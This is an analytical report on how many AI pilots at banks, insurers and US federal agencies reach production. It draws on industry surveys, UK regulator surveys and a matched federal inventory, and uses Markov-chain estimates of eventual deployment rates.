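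Restarts like Hulbert's can inflate failure rates. Suppose a bank wants a tool that checks loan documents, tries three vendors, drops two and deploys the third. The failure rate is 67% if each pilot is counted separately, but zero if the three are counted as one use case. S&P Global asked about projects in proof of concept, so its 46% may include such restarts.

Firms also deploy tools that do little for their profits. In S&P Global's 2024 data, 46% of organisations that had invested in generative AI reported no strong positive impact on any of seven business objectives, such as revenue growth or cost management, even though most AI-investing organisations already had the technology in production. Among the energy companies in the 2026 survey, 63% of respondents expected most of their projects not to produce a positive return within 12 months, but 40% said projects had exceeded expectations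 for efficiency and productivity. A bank may also keep a tool for monitoring suspicious payments, even if it earns nothing, because the bank needs to do the monitoring.

Forecasters should take MIT's finding seriously, despite its small sample, when estimating AI's effect on bank profits, but they can mostly ignore it when estimating how many AI systems banks will be running in two years.

### How many of the 50 survive

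The better surveys imply quite different results for a pipeline of 50 projects. S&P Global's 2024 average implies up to 27 deployments, and its 2026 figures imply between about 18 and 37. Bain's weakest categories, where only a fifth of pilots were moving to scale, would give 10. By contrast, Oriserve's *Most AI Pilots Do Reach Production*, an AI vendor's summary of a study by the research firm Metrigy, reports that 85% of 756 companies said fewer than 40% of their pilots failed to reach production. At those companies, more than 30 of the 50 would go live.

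These results are hard to reconcile with S&P Global's average abandonment rate of 46%. The surveys differ in their respondents, their dates and perhaps their meaning of "pilot", and both rely on people's memories of their own employers' projects, which they have some reason to recall favorably. But none of the surveys that measured the step into production found a failure rate near 95%, or even near the 80% attributed to RAND.

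The claim that most pilots lead nowhere is unproven, and the popular version that puts the figure at 95% is wrong. Sceptics are right that firms start pilots cheaply and abandon a large share of them, probably between a quarter and a half, and that many of the survivors stay in one department or one channel. The abandonment rate could easily be higher at banks and insurers, since S&P Global's and Metrigy's samples cover many industries that have no supervisor. Adding all 50 pipeline projects to the 50 already in production would overstate future deployment, but extrapolating from the deployed projects alone would understate it, given that more than a third of the initiatives in S&P Global's 2026 survey were live within a year of launch.

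## What happened to projects that were followed over time

People who trust pipelines as a guide to deployment and people who doubt them both rely mostly on surveys that ask respondents to recall what became of their employers' pilots. A better test is to list the projects in a pipeline on one date and check the same projects a year later.

To find out what happened to projects between two surveys, a forecaster has to match individual projects across them, because the same totals can result from very different outcomes. A bank that reports 50 pilots one December and 50 the next may have deployed all the old ones and started 50 more, cancelled them all and started 50 more, or kept the same 50 going. Knowing that the bank also has 20 more tools in use would help only a little, since it could have launched 40 and switched off 20 old ones.

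Banks and insurers rarely publish lists of AI projects that would let outsiders follow them over time, but Das and colleagues did this for US federal agencies by linking editions of the federal inventory. They were studying whether the public can hold agencies to account for their AI, so their deployment figures appear only in an appendix. Those figures are still the most direct evidence on whether projects in a regulated sector's pipeline get deployed.

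### Matching the entries

Das and colleagues had no identifiers to rely on, so they compared names and descriptions, and only between entries from the same agency. A program first linked entries with identical titles, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and the words "AI" and "artificial intelligence". Where several entries shared a title, it used the bureau's name to tell them apart. It also linked two entries if one had a long title and the other's title began with it, which caught a National Archives search tool that had gained a nickname in brackets. These rules produced 1,162 links.

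For the remaining entries, the program gave every possible pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. The title counted for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the bureau for 8%. An assignment algorithm then proposed the best set of one-to-one matches, and Dipto Das, the first author, reviewed the 186 most plausible pairs by hand. He accepted 170, including the pair "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51. He rejected 16, including the pair "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

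False matches are probably rare, because 87% of the 1,332 links between 2024 and 2025 entries join identical or nearly identical titles. Missed matches are a bigger concern, because 801 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 have no match in 2025.

### One year in the federal pipeline

The table is based on counts from Das and colleagues. Each row takes the uses that were at one stage in 2024 and shows where they stood in 2025, with percentages of the row total.

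| Stage in 2024 | Pre-deployment in 2025 | Pilot in 2025 | Deployed in 2025 | Retired in 2025 | Unknown or other in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 269 (50%) | 51 (9%) | 75 (14%) | 128 (24%) | 20 (4%) | 543 |
| Pilot | 21 (12%) | 62 (36%) | 51 (30%) | 29 (17%) | 8 (5%) | 171 |
| Deployed | 16 (3%) | 5 (1%) | 450 (77%) | 80 (14%) | 33 (6%) | 584 |
| Retired | 0 | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) | 21 (81%) | 2 (8%) | 26 |
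| Unknown or other | 7 (88%) | 0 | 1 (13%) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 313 (23%) | 119 (9%) | 579 (43%) | 258 (19%) | 63 (5%) | 1,332 |

Of the 543 uses in pre-deployment in 2024, agencies had deployed 75 (14%) by 2025, moved 51 (9%) into a pilot and retired 128 (24%), while 269 (50%) were still in pre-deployment. Agencies deployed a larger share of the 171 uses that were already pilots in 2024, and retired a smaller share. They had deployed 51 (30%) and retired 29 (17%) by 2025, while 62 (36%) were still pilots and 21 (12%) had gone back to pre-deployment.

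The 2024 pipeline held 714 uses in total. A year later, most of them (403, or 56%) were still in the pipeline. Agencies had dropped more of the others (157, or 22%) than they had deployed (126, or 18%).

Of the 584 uses already deployed, agencies still reported 450 (77%) as deployed in 2025 and had retired 80 (14%). The pipeline supplied 126 new deployments and three came from other rows, but 134 uses left the deployed group, so the number of deployed uses in the matched set fell from 584 to 579. Adding the whole pipeline to the deployed total would have given a forecast of 1,298.

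Federal use of AI may have grown even though the matched total stayed flat. The matched set excludes the 2,279 entries in the 2025 file that have no match in 2024, including any projects that first appeared in 2025. Any of these that agencies had already deployed by 2025 would have gone into use without appearing in the matched pipeline. The matched total itself would have risen by about 5% if all 33 deployed uses whose later stage is unknown were still running.

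The table also shows that agencies deployed 126 uses from the pipeline, which two separate surveys of the same uses would have missed because a similar number left the deployed category. In the totals, the pipeline shrank from 714 to 432, deployed uses fell from 584 to 579 and retired uses rose from 26 to 258. Those figures alone would suggest that agencies had scrapped part of the pipeline and deployed nothing from it.

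### From one-year rates to eventual deployment

Many of the 269 uses that had not moved may still go into use, which the one-year rate of 14% doesn't measure. One way to estimate how many will is to assume that the first year's chances of moving from each stage apply in every later year, however long a use has been at that stage. This kind of model is called a Markov chain.

The calculation excludes the 28 pipeline uses whose 2025 stage is unknown, leaving 523 in pre-deployment and 163 in pilot. P is the chance that a use in pre-deployment is ever deployed, and Q is the same chance for a use in pilot.

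Of the 523 uses in pre-deployment, 75 were deployed within the year. The 51 that became pilots now have a chance Q, and the 269 that stayed put have the same chance P as before. The 128 retired uses add nothing. So:

523P = 75 + 51Q + 269P, which simplifies to 254P = 75 + 51Q.

Of the 163 pilots, 51 were deployed, 21 went back to pre-deployment and 62 stayed pilots:

163Q = 51 + 21P + 62Q, which simplifies to 101Q = 51 + 21P.

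Solving the two equations gives P ≈ 0.41 and Q ≈ 0.59, so agencies would eventually deploy about 41% of uses in pre-deployment and 59% of pilots. Of the 254 uses that left pre-deployment during the year, agencies deployed 75 directly, and deploying 59% of the 51 new pilots would add about 30. The total is 105 of 254, which matches the 41%.

These rates are much higher than the one-year rates because undecided projects get another chance to be deployed each year. Under the same assumptions, the share of projects deployed grows as follows.

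| Time since the 2024 inventory | Deployed from pre-deployment | Deployed from pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% | 31% |
| 2 years | 25% | 45% |
| 3 years | 31% | 52% |
| 5 years | 38% | 57% |
| Eventually | 41% | 59% |

Of the uses in pre-deployment, 14% were deployed within a year and 41% were deployed eventually. Applying the 41% rate to next year would therefore predict about three times too many deployments, while treating 14% as the final rate would exclude most of the projects that will succeed. Surveys of failure rates may disagree partly because many of them set no time limit.

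The model counts a use as a success as soon as an agency deploys it, even if the agency switches it off the following year. Agencies retired about 14% of deployed uses in a single year, so the number still running after five years would be well below the number ever deployed.

### Projects that have not finished

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they don't know how long those patients will live. Statisticians call such cases censored, and leaving them out biases the results towards outcomes that tend to happen quickly.

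Judging an AI pipeline by the projects that finish early can make the success rate look too low or too high. It will look too low if an insurer can drop a bad idea in a month but needs two years to connect a good one to its claims system, because most of the early finishers will be failures. It will look too high if ready-made tools go live within weeks while hopeless custom projects drag on. The federal data show how much the estimate depends on how a forecaster treats unfinished uses.

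| Treatment of uses still in the pipeline after a year | Success rate from pre-deployment | Success rate from pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 14% | 31% |
| Leave them out | 37% | 64% |
| Assume they keep moving at the same rates | 41% | 59% |
| Count them all as successes | 76% | 82% |

The only certainty is that the true figure for these uses lies between the top and bottom rows. The 41% estimate assumes that a use that has been stuck for a year is as likely to move as a new one, which is probably too optimistic. Easy projects tend to leave a pipeline first, and some of those left behind may belong to teams that no longer exist. If half of the 269 unmoved uses never move, the eventual rate from pre-deployment drops from 41% to about 30%.

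The federal rates probably understate how quickly agencies will deploy new projects, because annual inventories over-represent slow ones. A project that takes four years appears in four inventories, while one that takes four months may appear in none. The rates are more useful for forecasting what will happen to an existing pipeline.

### Reasons for caution about the federal rates

The 801 unmatched entries could change the results a great deal. An agency could have ended the use behind an entry, renamed it, split it, merged it with another or moved it to a different bureau. If pipeline uses went missing at the same rate as entries in general, about 430 are absent from the table. If agencies had also abandoned all of those, the one-year deployment rate for the whole pipeline would fall from 18% to 11%, and the eventual rates would fall to about 15% for uses in pre-deployment and 27% for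 those in pilot.

That assumption is very pessimistic. The matched set includes 258 retired uses, which shows that many agencies do list discontinued uses, as OMB requires. Some missing entries may even be successes, because a tool is likely to get a new name when it stops being a prototype, as the "Taxpayer 90" example suggests.

Agencies also listed common commercial tools in individual entries in 2024 but reported them together in 2025. The share of agencies that reported using such tools to summarise long reports rose from 39% to 87%, partly because of the new format. If an agency was still testing such a tool in 2024 and then gave it to all its staff, the entry could have disappeared from the main list because the project had succeeded.

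Stage labels are another source of error. Das and colleagues had to count the 2024 stage "Implementation and Assessment" as a pilot, although the name could equally describe a system an agency had already approved and was installing. If some of the 171 pilots were really approved systems, the 59% is too high for true pilots. The 21 uses that went from deployed back to pilot or pre-deployment may include a few that agencies withdrew for repairs, but others probably just received a different label.

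Agencies also fill in the inventory themselves, and their answers can change all at once. The Department of the Interior mostly answered yes to a question about security authorisation in 2024 and mostly no in 2025, reversing its answer for 52 matched uses. The department is unlikely to have changed that many systems in a year. It is more likely that someone interpreted the question differently. If one large department tidied up its list in one go, that could account for many of the 128 retirements from pre-deployment. A new administration also replaced the rules on federal AI between the two inventories, which made the year unusual.

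Finally, rates from federal agencies may not apply to banks. Many federal uses of AI involve scientific data, medical images or law enforcement, and agencies do not have to earn a profit. A bank that expects a return on its investment might cancel a weak pilot sooner than an agency would, or fund a promising one without waiting for the next budget. The federal rates are a reasonable starting point for a bank's pipeline, but a forecaster would want to compare them with data from banks.

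### Infosys's counts from large banks

The largest published counts for banks come from the *Bank Tech Index*, a survey by Infosys, an Indian IT services company that has many banks as clients. In December 2024 and again in December 2025, Infosys asked 400 of the world's largest banks, all with assets above $10 billion, what stage their AI initiatives had reached. According to Infosys' *How European banks are building AI that lasts*, the total grew 12%, from 56,372 initiatives (about 141 per bank) to 63,415 (about 159 per bank).

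Infosys (2025) reported that 49% of the initiatives were not yet deployed in December 2024. Banks had cancelled 11% before deployment and 7% after it. The other 33% were in use, including 8% that generated no business value. The figures for the following year are spread over several publications. Infosys (2026) reported that 25,289 initiatives had reached deployment by December 2025 and that banks had since cancelled 14% of them. Cancellations before deployment had risen by 33%.

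These figures are enough to estimate the number at each stage in both years. For December 2025, a 33% increase on the earlier 6,200 cancellations before deployment gives about 8,200. Subtracting those and the 25,289 from the total leaves the pipeline.

| Stage | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet deployed | 27,600 (49%) | 29,900 (47%) |
| Cancelled before deployment | 6,200 (11%) | 8,200 (13%) |
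| Deployed and still in use | 18,600 (33%) | 21,700 (34%) |
| Cancelled after deployment | 3,900 (7%) | 3,500 (6%) |
| All initiatives | 56,372 | 63,415 |

The shares in the table changed little. In both years, almost half of the initiatives were in the pipeline and about a third were in use. By the stock-and-flow reasoning, this could happen in a sector that finishes and replaces thousands of projects a year or in one where most projects barely move.

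The counts are also imprecise because banks can define an initiative in different ways. Infosys mentions that a platform at the Singaporean bank DBS supports more than 1,500 models, which one respondent might count as a single initiative and another as 1,500. The category for undeployed projects is confusing because its label covers initiatives that had "created proof-of-concept or pilot or production", so banks may have put some finished systems there.

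### A quarter or 59% with business value

In the first survey, a quarter of AI initiatives generated business value. In the second, 59% did, which Infosys (2026) presented under the heading "Business value rises". A reader comparing the two could easily conclude that banks had become much better at getting value from AI.

The two percentages have different denominators. The 25% is a share of all initiatives, including the half that were still in the pipeline and could not have generated value yet. The 59% is a share of initiatives that had reached deployment, including those cancelled afterwards. Among initiatives that had reached deployment, the share fell from about 62% (25 of 40) in December 2024 to 59%. Among all initiatives, it fell from 25% to about 24%.

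The number of initiatives generating value rose by about 6%, from about 14,100 to 14,900, which was half the growth rate of initiatives overall. The small falls may be rounding errors because Infosys published only whole percentages for the first survey, but there is no sign of the improvement the two headline figures seem to show.

The article on European banks has a similar problem. It states that nearly 62% of their deployed initiatives generate more business value than those of their peers. Infosys presumably meant that nearly 62% generate business value, compared with 59% across all the banks surveyed.

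### Yearly or cumulative cancellations

For forecasting, it matters more whether the cancellations are yearly or cumulative, which the published figures don't specify. A cumulative total for 2025 would still include a project that a bank cancelled in 2023, while a yearly total would include only projects cancelled in the previous 12 months. The two readings therefore imply very different numbers of cancellations in 2025.

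| What banks did during 2025 | If cancellations are cumulative | If cancellations are yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,000 | 17,200 |
| Cancelled before deployment | 2,000 | 8,200 |
| Deployed | 2,700 | 6,700 |
| Cancelled after deployment | −400 | 3,500 |

In the cumulative case, each number is the difference between the two surveys. In the yearly case, initiatives cancelled during 2024 drop off the list, so banks must have started many more to reach 63,415. In the cumulative case, cancellations before deployment equalled about 7% of the 27,600 initiatives in the pipeline at the start of the year, and deployments equalled about 10%. In the yearly case, the figures were about 30% and 24%.

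The negative number in the table is a good reason to read the figures as yearly rather than cumulative. The number of projects cancelled after deployment fell by about 400, and a cumulative count cannot fall. Rounding could just about explain the drop, but only if banks cancelled no deployed initiatives in 2025, which is hard to believe. It could also be that the two surveys covered different banks, or that respondents estimated their shares loosely.

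If the yearly reading is right, the banks, like the federal agencies, deployed about eight projects for every ten they dropped before deployment. The match is probably partly coincidence, because the bank figures are based on rounded percentages and include initiatives that banks started and finished within 2025, which the federal table leaves out. Still, it is some evidence that the federal ratio is not unique to government.

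The yearly reading also affects how to interpret the 33% rise in cancellations. Dennis Gada, Infosys's global head of banking, told Dhruvaraj that the rise showed banks were "failing fast and cheap". He may be right, but cancellations would also rise if banks had simply started more projects, or if they were finally clearing out pilots from 2023. Clearing out old pilots would make the remaining pipeline more promising, while a higher cancellation rate among new projects would make it less so.

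Two snapshots cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show when banks started the cancelled projects. They also do not show whether the 29,900 initiatives in the pipeline in December 2025 were mostly new or left over from the 27,600 a year earlier. Infosys could answer both questions by asking the same banks what happened to the initiatives they reported the year before. Das and colleagues had to reconstruct this information from titles and descriptions.

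## Whether firms' own plans to adopt AI have come true

Many banks and insurers report their AI plans in surveys, and later surveys can show whether firms carried them out. UK finance is the best place to check this because the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed firms about AI four times, publishing the results in 2019, 2022, 2024 and October 2026. Each of the first three surveys contains at least one forecast.

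### The share of firms using AI

In 2022, 58% of responding firms used AI and another 14% planned to within three years. If every plan had come true and no firm had stopped using AI, the share would have reached 72% in 2025. The Bank of England found that it was already 75% in 2024. In that survey, another 10% of firms planned to start within three years, which would have brought the share to 85% by late 2027. It was 86% in the 2026 survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

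| Forecast made in | Firms responding | Using AI | Planning to | Implied forecast | Next survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71 | 58% | 14% | 72% by 2025 | 75% in 2024 |
| 2024 | 118 | 75% | 10% | 85% by 2027 | 86% in 2026 |

On these figures, firms adopted AI as they had planned, about a year early. Their plans also predicted use better than the earlier trend did. Use rose 17 points between 2022 and 2024, and assuming the same rise again would have given a forecast of 92% for 2026.

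The forecasts come from very few firms, though. Global Trading's *Legacy systems and regulation hamper machine learning deployment* gives the 2022 sample as 71, so the 14% who planned to adopt AI were about ten firms. The 10% in 2024 were about twelve. The 2022 plans may also have been fairly likely to come true, because these firms had probably begun work already. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) put the share of firms "using or developing" machine learning at 72%, which is the sum of the 58% using it and the 14% planning to.

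Different firms answer the survey each time, which could account for a good part of the rise. In 2024, 95% of the 19 insurers and 94% of the 18 international banks used AI. That is about 35 of 37 firms, which leaves about 53 users among the other 81, or 66%. If the two groups with the highest use had made up half of the sample instead of just under a third, the overall share would have been about 80%, five points higher, even with no change in any firm's use of AI. The whole rise between 2024 and 2026 was 11 points. DIGIT reports that the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and in the scope of the survey limit comparisons between years.

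Firms also choose whether to take part. When the 2026 survey opened, Whittaker (2026), of the law firm Burges Salmon, noted that it was voluntary. A small broker with no AI has little reason to fill in an AI questionnaire, so each survey probably overstates AI use in the whole sector. This bias matters less for the trend if it stays the same from survey to survey, but nobody knows whether it does.

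The regulators sent the 2019 survey to almost 300 firms and received 106 responses. Two-thirds of respondents were already using machine learning in some form, according to Connolly, in *Bank of England finds two-thirds of industry using machine learning*. The 2022 figure was 58%, nine points lower. Gilbert + Tobin (2022), an Australian law firm, instead compared the 2019 figure of 67% with the 72% that were using or developing machine learning in 2022, a rise of five points. UK banks are unlikely to have abandoned machine learning between the two surveys, so either the questions differed or the change of sample moved the result by nine points or more. If a change of sample can do that, the near-perfect match between firms' plans and later adoption in 2024 and 2026 was partly luck.

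### How many uses each firm expected

Firms also forecast how widely they would use AI, which is a stricter test of their plans than whether they use it at all. In the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), the median firm had machine learning live in two business areas and expected that number to more than double within three years. By 2022 applications had spread to more business areas, as firms expected, but this doesn't show that the number had doubled.

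In 2022 firms made a more ambitious forecast, expecting the median number of machine learning applications to grow 3.5-fold in three years, which is 2.3-fold in two years at a steady rate. The median in 2024 was nine use cases, so growth was on schedule if the 2022 median was about four, and behind schedule if it was higher.

In 2024 the median firm had nine AI use cases and expected to have 21 by late 2027. At a steady pace, it would have had about 16 in 2026. The best available check is the share of firms with ten or fewer use cases. In 2024 this was 56% of firms using AI, and respondents expected it to fall to 31% in three years, which implies about 39% in 2026. Almost half of firms in the 2026 survey reported ten or fewer AI systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

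Whether that counts as a miss depends on what "almost half" is a share of. If it is a share of the firms using AI, the figure has moved only about seven of the expected 25 points with two of the three years gone, well behind the forecast. If it is a share of all respondents, it includes the 14% with no AI. Excluding them leaves about 41% of AI users with ten or fewer systems ((49 − 14) / 86), which is almost exactly on schedule. The change of wording from "use cases" in 2024 to "systems" may also lower the count, because an assistant that drafts letters and summarises reports is one system but two use cases.

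Wraight reports that firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material in 2026, compared with 16% in 2024, but that the number of such systems had risen. Both can be true only if the total number of systems more than doubled. For every 100 systems in 2024, there would have to be more than about 229 in 2026 (16 divided by 0.07). The number of respondents also rose by two-thirds, from 118 to 196, so the average number of systems per respondent grew by at least about a quarter, after allowing for rounding. The forecast required growth of about 76% by 2026, so these figures don't show whether firms met it or fell well short.

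The average number of AI systems per firm can move very differently from the median, because a few firms run a large share of the systems. The ten firms with the most systems held 43% of the total in 2026. In 2024 the median was 39 use cases for large UK banks and 49 for large international banks, compared with nine for all firms. Someone forecasting how many AI systems UK finance will run in 2028 would do better to ask those ten firms about their plans than to refine the estimate for the median firm.

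### Why plans succeed when most projects fail

Firms adopted AI at least as fast as they had predicted, but US federal agencies deployed only 14% of their pre-deployment projects within a year. Deloitte's respondents also got a smaller share of their experiments into production than they had predicted. These results are consistent because a firm counts as a user of AI if just one project succeeds, even if most of its others fail.

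Let a firm have *n* projects, each with a probability *p* of reaching production, and let the projects succeed or fail independently of each other. Each project fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a firm has nine projects and each has the federal one-year rate of *p* = 0.14, the chance that none reaches production within a year is 0.86⁹, or about 26%. So about 74% of such firms would truthfully report a year later that they used AI, although 86% of all the firms' projects had not reached production. The average firm would have deployed 1.26 of its nine projects.

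A longer horizon also makes a firm's plan more likely to come true. About 31% of federal projects in pre-deployment are deployed within three years, and at that rate a firm with only five pre-deployment projects has an 84% chance of deploying at least one. Forecasters should therefore expect most firms that plan to use AI within three years to do so, but they can infer very little about those firms' pipelines from this.

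The firm-level figure also doesn't determine the success rate of projects. A firm with two projects that each have a 50% chance of success likewise has a 75% chance of at least one success. If 75% of firms in a sector become users, the share of projects that work could be a half or a seventh.

The share of firms using AI is also very unlikely to fall, because a firm stops counting as a user only when it switches off its last system. A bank could retire half its tools without changing the survey result. Agencies retired about 14% of their deployed uses in a year. If a bank with nine tools retired each one independently at that rate, the chance that it would retire all nine in the same year would be about one in 50 million.

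### When projects fail together

The formula assumes that projects fail independently, which is often wrong in a real firm. The motor insurer's claims tool and its invoice checker may need the same connection to an old core system, wait for the same approval committee, or lose their funding in the same budget freeze.

Some of these shared causes, such as bad data that affects all nine of a bank's projects, last for years. Data quality and access to talent were the top two barriers to AI in finance in 2020, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance still lists both among the core constraints in 2026. 49% of traditional financial institutions cited data availability and quality as a problem, compared with 34% of fintechs.

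In the extreme case, a firm's projects all succeed or all fail, so nine projects are no better than one. The table below shows a more realistic case with two kinds of firm. Half of the firms have good data and modern systems, and their projects succeed 27% of the time. The other half have neither, and their projects succeed 1% of the time. The average success rate is 14% in every column.

| Projects per firm | Chance of at least one success if projects are independent | If half the firms are well prepared and half are not | If a firm's projects all succeed or all fail |
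|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 36% | 32% | 14% |
| 9 | 74% | 51% | 14% |
| 20 | 95% | 59% | 14% |

The sector deploys an average of 1.26 of every nine projects started in each case, but the deployed projects are spread differently across firms. With two kinds of firm, a well-prepared one deploys an average of 2.4 of its nine projects and an unprepared one deploys 0.09, so nearly all of the new systems end up in half of the firms. The UK figures look somewhat like this, with ten firms holding 43% of the systems, though large banks would have more systems than small brokers anyway.

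The middle column also gives a reason to look at which firms have not yet adopted AI. By 2026 only 14% of UK respondents were not using it. If these are mostly firms with bad data and old systems, their plans will succeed less often than the 2022 plans did, and forecasts based on the good record of earlier plans will be too optimistic.

Projects can also fail at many firms at once. Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the 2026 survey, so a serious security failure at one of them could stop work at dozens of banks in the same month. Such shared risks don't change the average forecast for the sector, but they make very good and very bad years more likely than if projects succeeded or failed independently at each firm.

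### AI that never passes through a pipeline

Some AI goes into use without ever having been a project. The motor insurer's office software supplier adds a feature that summarises long emails. The IT department reads the terms and turns the feature on for 3,000 employees, with no business case or proof of concept and perhaps no pilot. The insurer would report the feature as in use in a December survey, though it was not in the pipeline in June.

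Firms reported that third-party products made up 17% of their AI uses in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. If the 2024 total is set at 100, the 2026 total was at least 229, and third-party products rose from 33 to at least 89. At those minimums, they account for about 44% of the growth in AI uses between the two surveys. A larger total in 2026 would make that share slightly lower, but not below 39%.

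Some of these systems did go through the pipeline. A bank that buys a fraud model will usually test it on its own transactions for months, and the model will be in the pipeline during that time, as one built in-house would be. So the 40% or so is better read as a rough ceiling on the growth that came from switched-on features. In 2024, third-party products were most common in human resources (65% of uses), risk and compliance (64%) and operations and IT (56%). Much of what a human resources department buys is packaged software, and a new AI feature in such a package may go live with the next update.

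The true number is probably higher than firms report, because firms cannot list models they don't know about. In 2024 respondents named embedded or "hidden" models among the three risks they expected to grow most. Two years later, according to Wraight, 24% claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built.

The main list in the US federal register similarly omits, by design, common office assistants, which agencies now report in a separate file. An agency that gives all its staff a drafting assistant adds nothing to its deployed total in the main list.

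AI features that suppliers switch on in software a bank already has can distort forecasts in two ways. Forecasters who add up the pipeline will miss these features and predict too little use, while those who estimate a conversion rate by comparing two surveys will count them as pipeline projects and get too high a rate. If a bank has 50 tools in use and 50 in its pipeline, and a year later has 70 in use, the pipeline seems to have converted at 40%. But if 12 of the 20 new tools were features in existing software, the real rate was 16%. Applying the 40% to next year's pipeline would overstate what the bank's own projects will deliver, perhaps badly if its suppliers add fewer features that year.

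New kinds of AI can also arrive too quickly for firms to include them in their plans. The 2022 survey came out seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT. By 2024 foundation models made up 17% of uses, and in 2026 generative AI, a largely overlapping category, made up 56% of systems. On the same index of 100, that is a rise from 17 to at least 128, so most of the growth since 2024 came from generative AI. Any 2022 forecast of 3.5 times as many applications that came true probably did so because of tools that hardly any bank had planned to use.

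### Insurers

Insurers' forecasts are harder to check in the same way. In the UK, 18 of the 19 insurers that responded in 2024 already used AI, so the share using it can hardly rise. A more interesting forecast dates from 2022, when insurers expected the largest absolute increase in the number of machine learning applications of any sector. Testing it requires counts of applications at insurers alone, and a later survey with 19 insurers provides limited evidence.

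EIOPA's survey of European insurers contains a forecast much like the Bank's. It found that 65% of insurers had "implemented" generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years, so the share would reach 88% by about 2028 if all of them followed through. It is too early to check this forecast, but it will be easy to meet because an insurer with only a proof of concept counts as a user. This means *p* in the formula is close to 1. EIOPA's earlier work on digitalisation covered all kinds of AI, so the generative AI figures do not continue that series.

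In the United States, the NAIC has surveyed motor, home, life and health insurers in turn. Each survey gives a good picture of one line of business at one time, but a rise in AI use from one survey to the next may only reflect differences between, for example, life and health insurers. Checking whether motor insurers carried out their plans requires a second survey of motor insurers, preferably with the same questions and the same companies.

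NAIC's questions about separate uses are useful for forecasting because a later survey can show that a plan to automate life insurance approvals failed, even if every life insurer in the country is using AI for something else by then.

### Where firms stood in 2026

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked firms what stage of AI adoption they had reached, not just whether they had adopted it, so its figures give a better idea of how many are still at the beginning. Of the financial firms it surveyed, 81% were adopting AI at some level, including 41% that were piloting it and 40% that were at the two advanced stages, "scaling" or "transforming".

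| | Not yet piloting | Piloting | Scaling or transforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firms, all AI | 19% | 41% | 40% |
| Financial firms, AI agents | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| Regulators, all AI | 48% | 33% | 20% |

A yes-or-no survey would put the first group at 81% if it counted pilots as use and at 40% if it did not, a larger difference than the UK series has shown in seven years. The result also depends on the mix of firms. Of the 203 fintechs in the sample, 47% had reached an advanced stage, compared with 30% of the 149 traditional institutions. For a forecast about established banks and insurers, 30% is the better starting point.

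Cambridge found that 42% of firms had fully deployed AI for software engineering, the industry's most mature use, and 33% were still developing it. So even in this use, 44% of the firms that had deployed or were developing it had not finished. Process automation was at the pilot stage or beyond at 79% of firms. It is less mature than software engineering, so no more than about 42% of firms can have fully deployed it, and at least 37% must still be developing it.

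Cambridge also found that 81% of the financial firms expected agentic AI to be "meaningfully achieved" by 2030. Only 23% are at an advanced stage now. If "meaningfully achieved" means the advanced stages, the forecast would require a rise of 58 percentage points in four years, compared with 14 and 10 points for the UK forecasts that came true. The phrase may mean something weaker, in which case nobody will be able to check whether the forecast came true.

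The agent figures in the 2026 UK survey look much higher than Cambridge's. DIGIT reports that 80% of firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. But only 105 of the 196 respondents completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents, and those firms probably had the most to say about agents. If none of the other 91 had deployed agents, the share among all respondents would be 43%.

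One forecast in that survey is specific enough to test well. AI agents handled automated customer communications at 16% of the firms, and the share would reach 34% if all plans for the next 12 months came true. About 19 of the 105 firms would have to go live within the year. If each had a single project already in pilot, and UK firms finished pilots at the federal rate of about 30% a year, six of the 19 would go live and the share would be about 22%. Firms with several such projects would have a better chance, as would firms whose existing software supplier releases an agent they only need to switch on.

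## Whether regulation makes a pipeline easier or harder to read

A bank that wants to deploy a customer-facing AI agent has to satisfy its own risk, legal and compliance teams, and sometimes a regulator. These approvals can make a pipeline figure either more or less reliable, depending on when they happen.

Suppose two sectors each produce 100 project ideas a year, half of which would fail a compliance review, and nothing else stops a project. In the first sector, firms review ideas before building anything, so 50 go into pilots and all 50 reach production. In the second, firms review projects after the pilot, so all 100 go into pilots and 50 reach production. Both sectors deploy 50 systems a year, but if a pilot lasts a year, a survey will find 50 pilots in the first sector and 100 in the second. A forecaster who expects every pilot to succeed will be right about the first sector but will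 predict twice as many deployments as actually occur in the second.

Late reviews can also create a queue. If reviewers in the second sector take six months to decide, about 50 more projects will be waiting at any time, and a survey may count them as pilots too.

The US federal inventory suggests that many projects fail late. On the estimates above, agencies eventually deploy about 59% of their pilots and 41% of uses at earlier stages. If early reviews removed most of the weak projects, the figure for pilots would be much closer to 100%. But agencies also stop pilots because of cost or disappointing results, so the comparison can't show how many projects fail because of approvals.

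### When the main approvals happen

Credit scoring and insurance pricing models face some of the most formal approvals in finance because they determine who gets a loan and how much people pay for cover.

| Approval | What it covers | When it happens | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation at US banks | Statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | Usually after development and before first use, followed by monitoring | Guidance that regulators do not enforce |
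| EU AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Credit scoring of individuals; pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance | During development and before launch, with further duties in use | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| US insurance rate filing | The prices an insurer charges, including prices set with a model | After the insurer has built the model, and before or soon after it charges the new prices | Binding state law |

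In April 2026, the three US federal banking regulators replaced model risk guidance from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validators examine a model's design and compare its outputs with what happened. They should be independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

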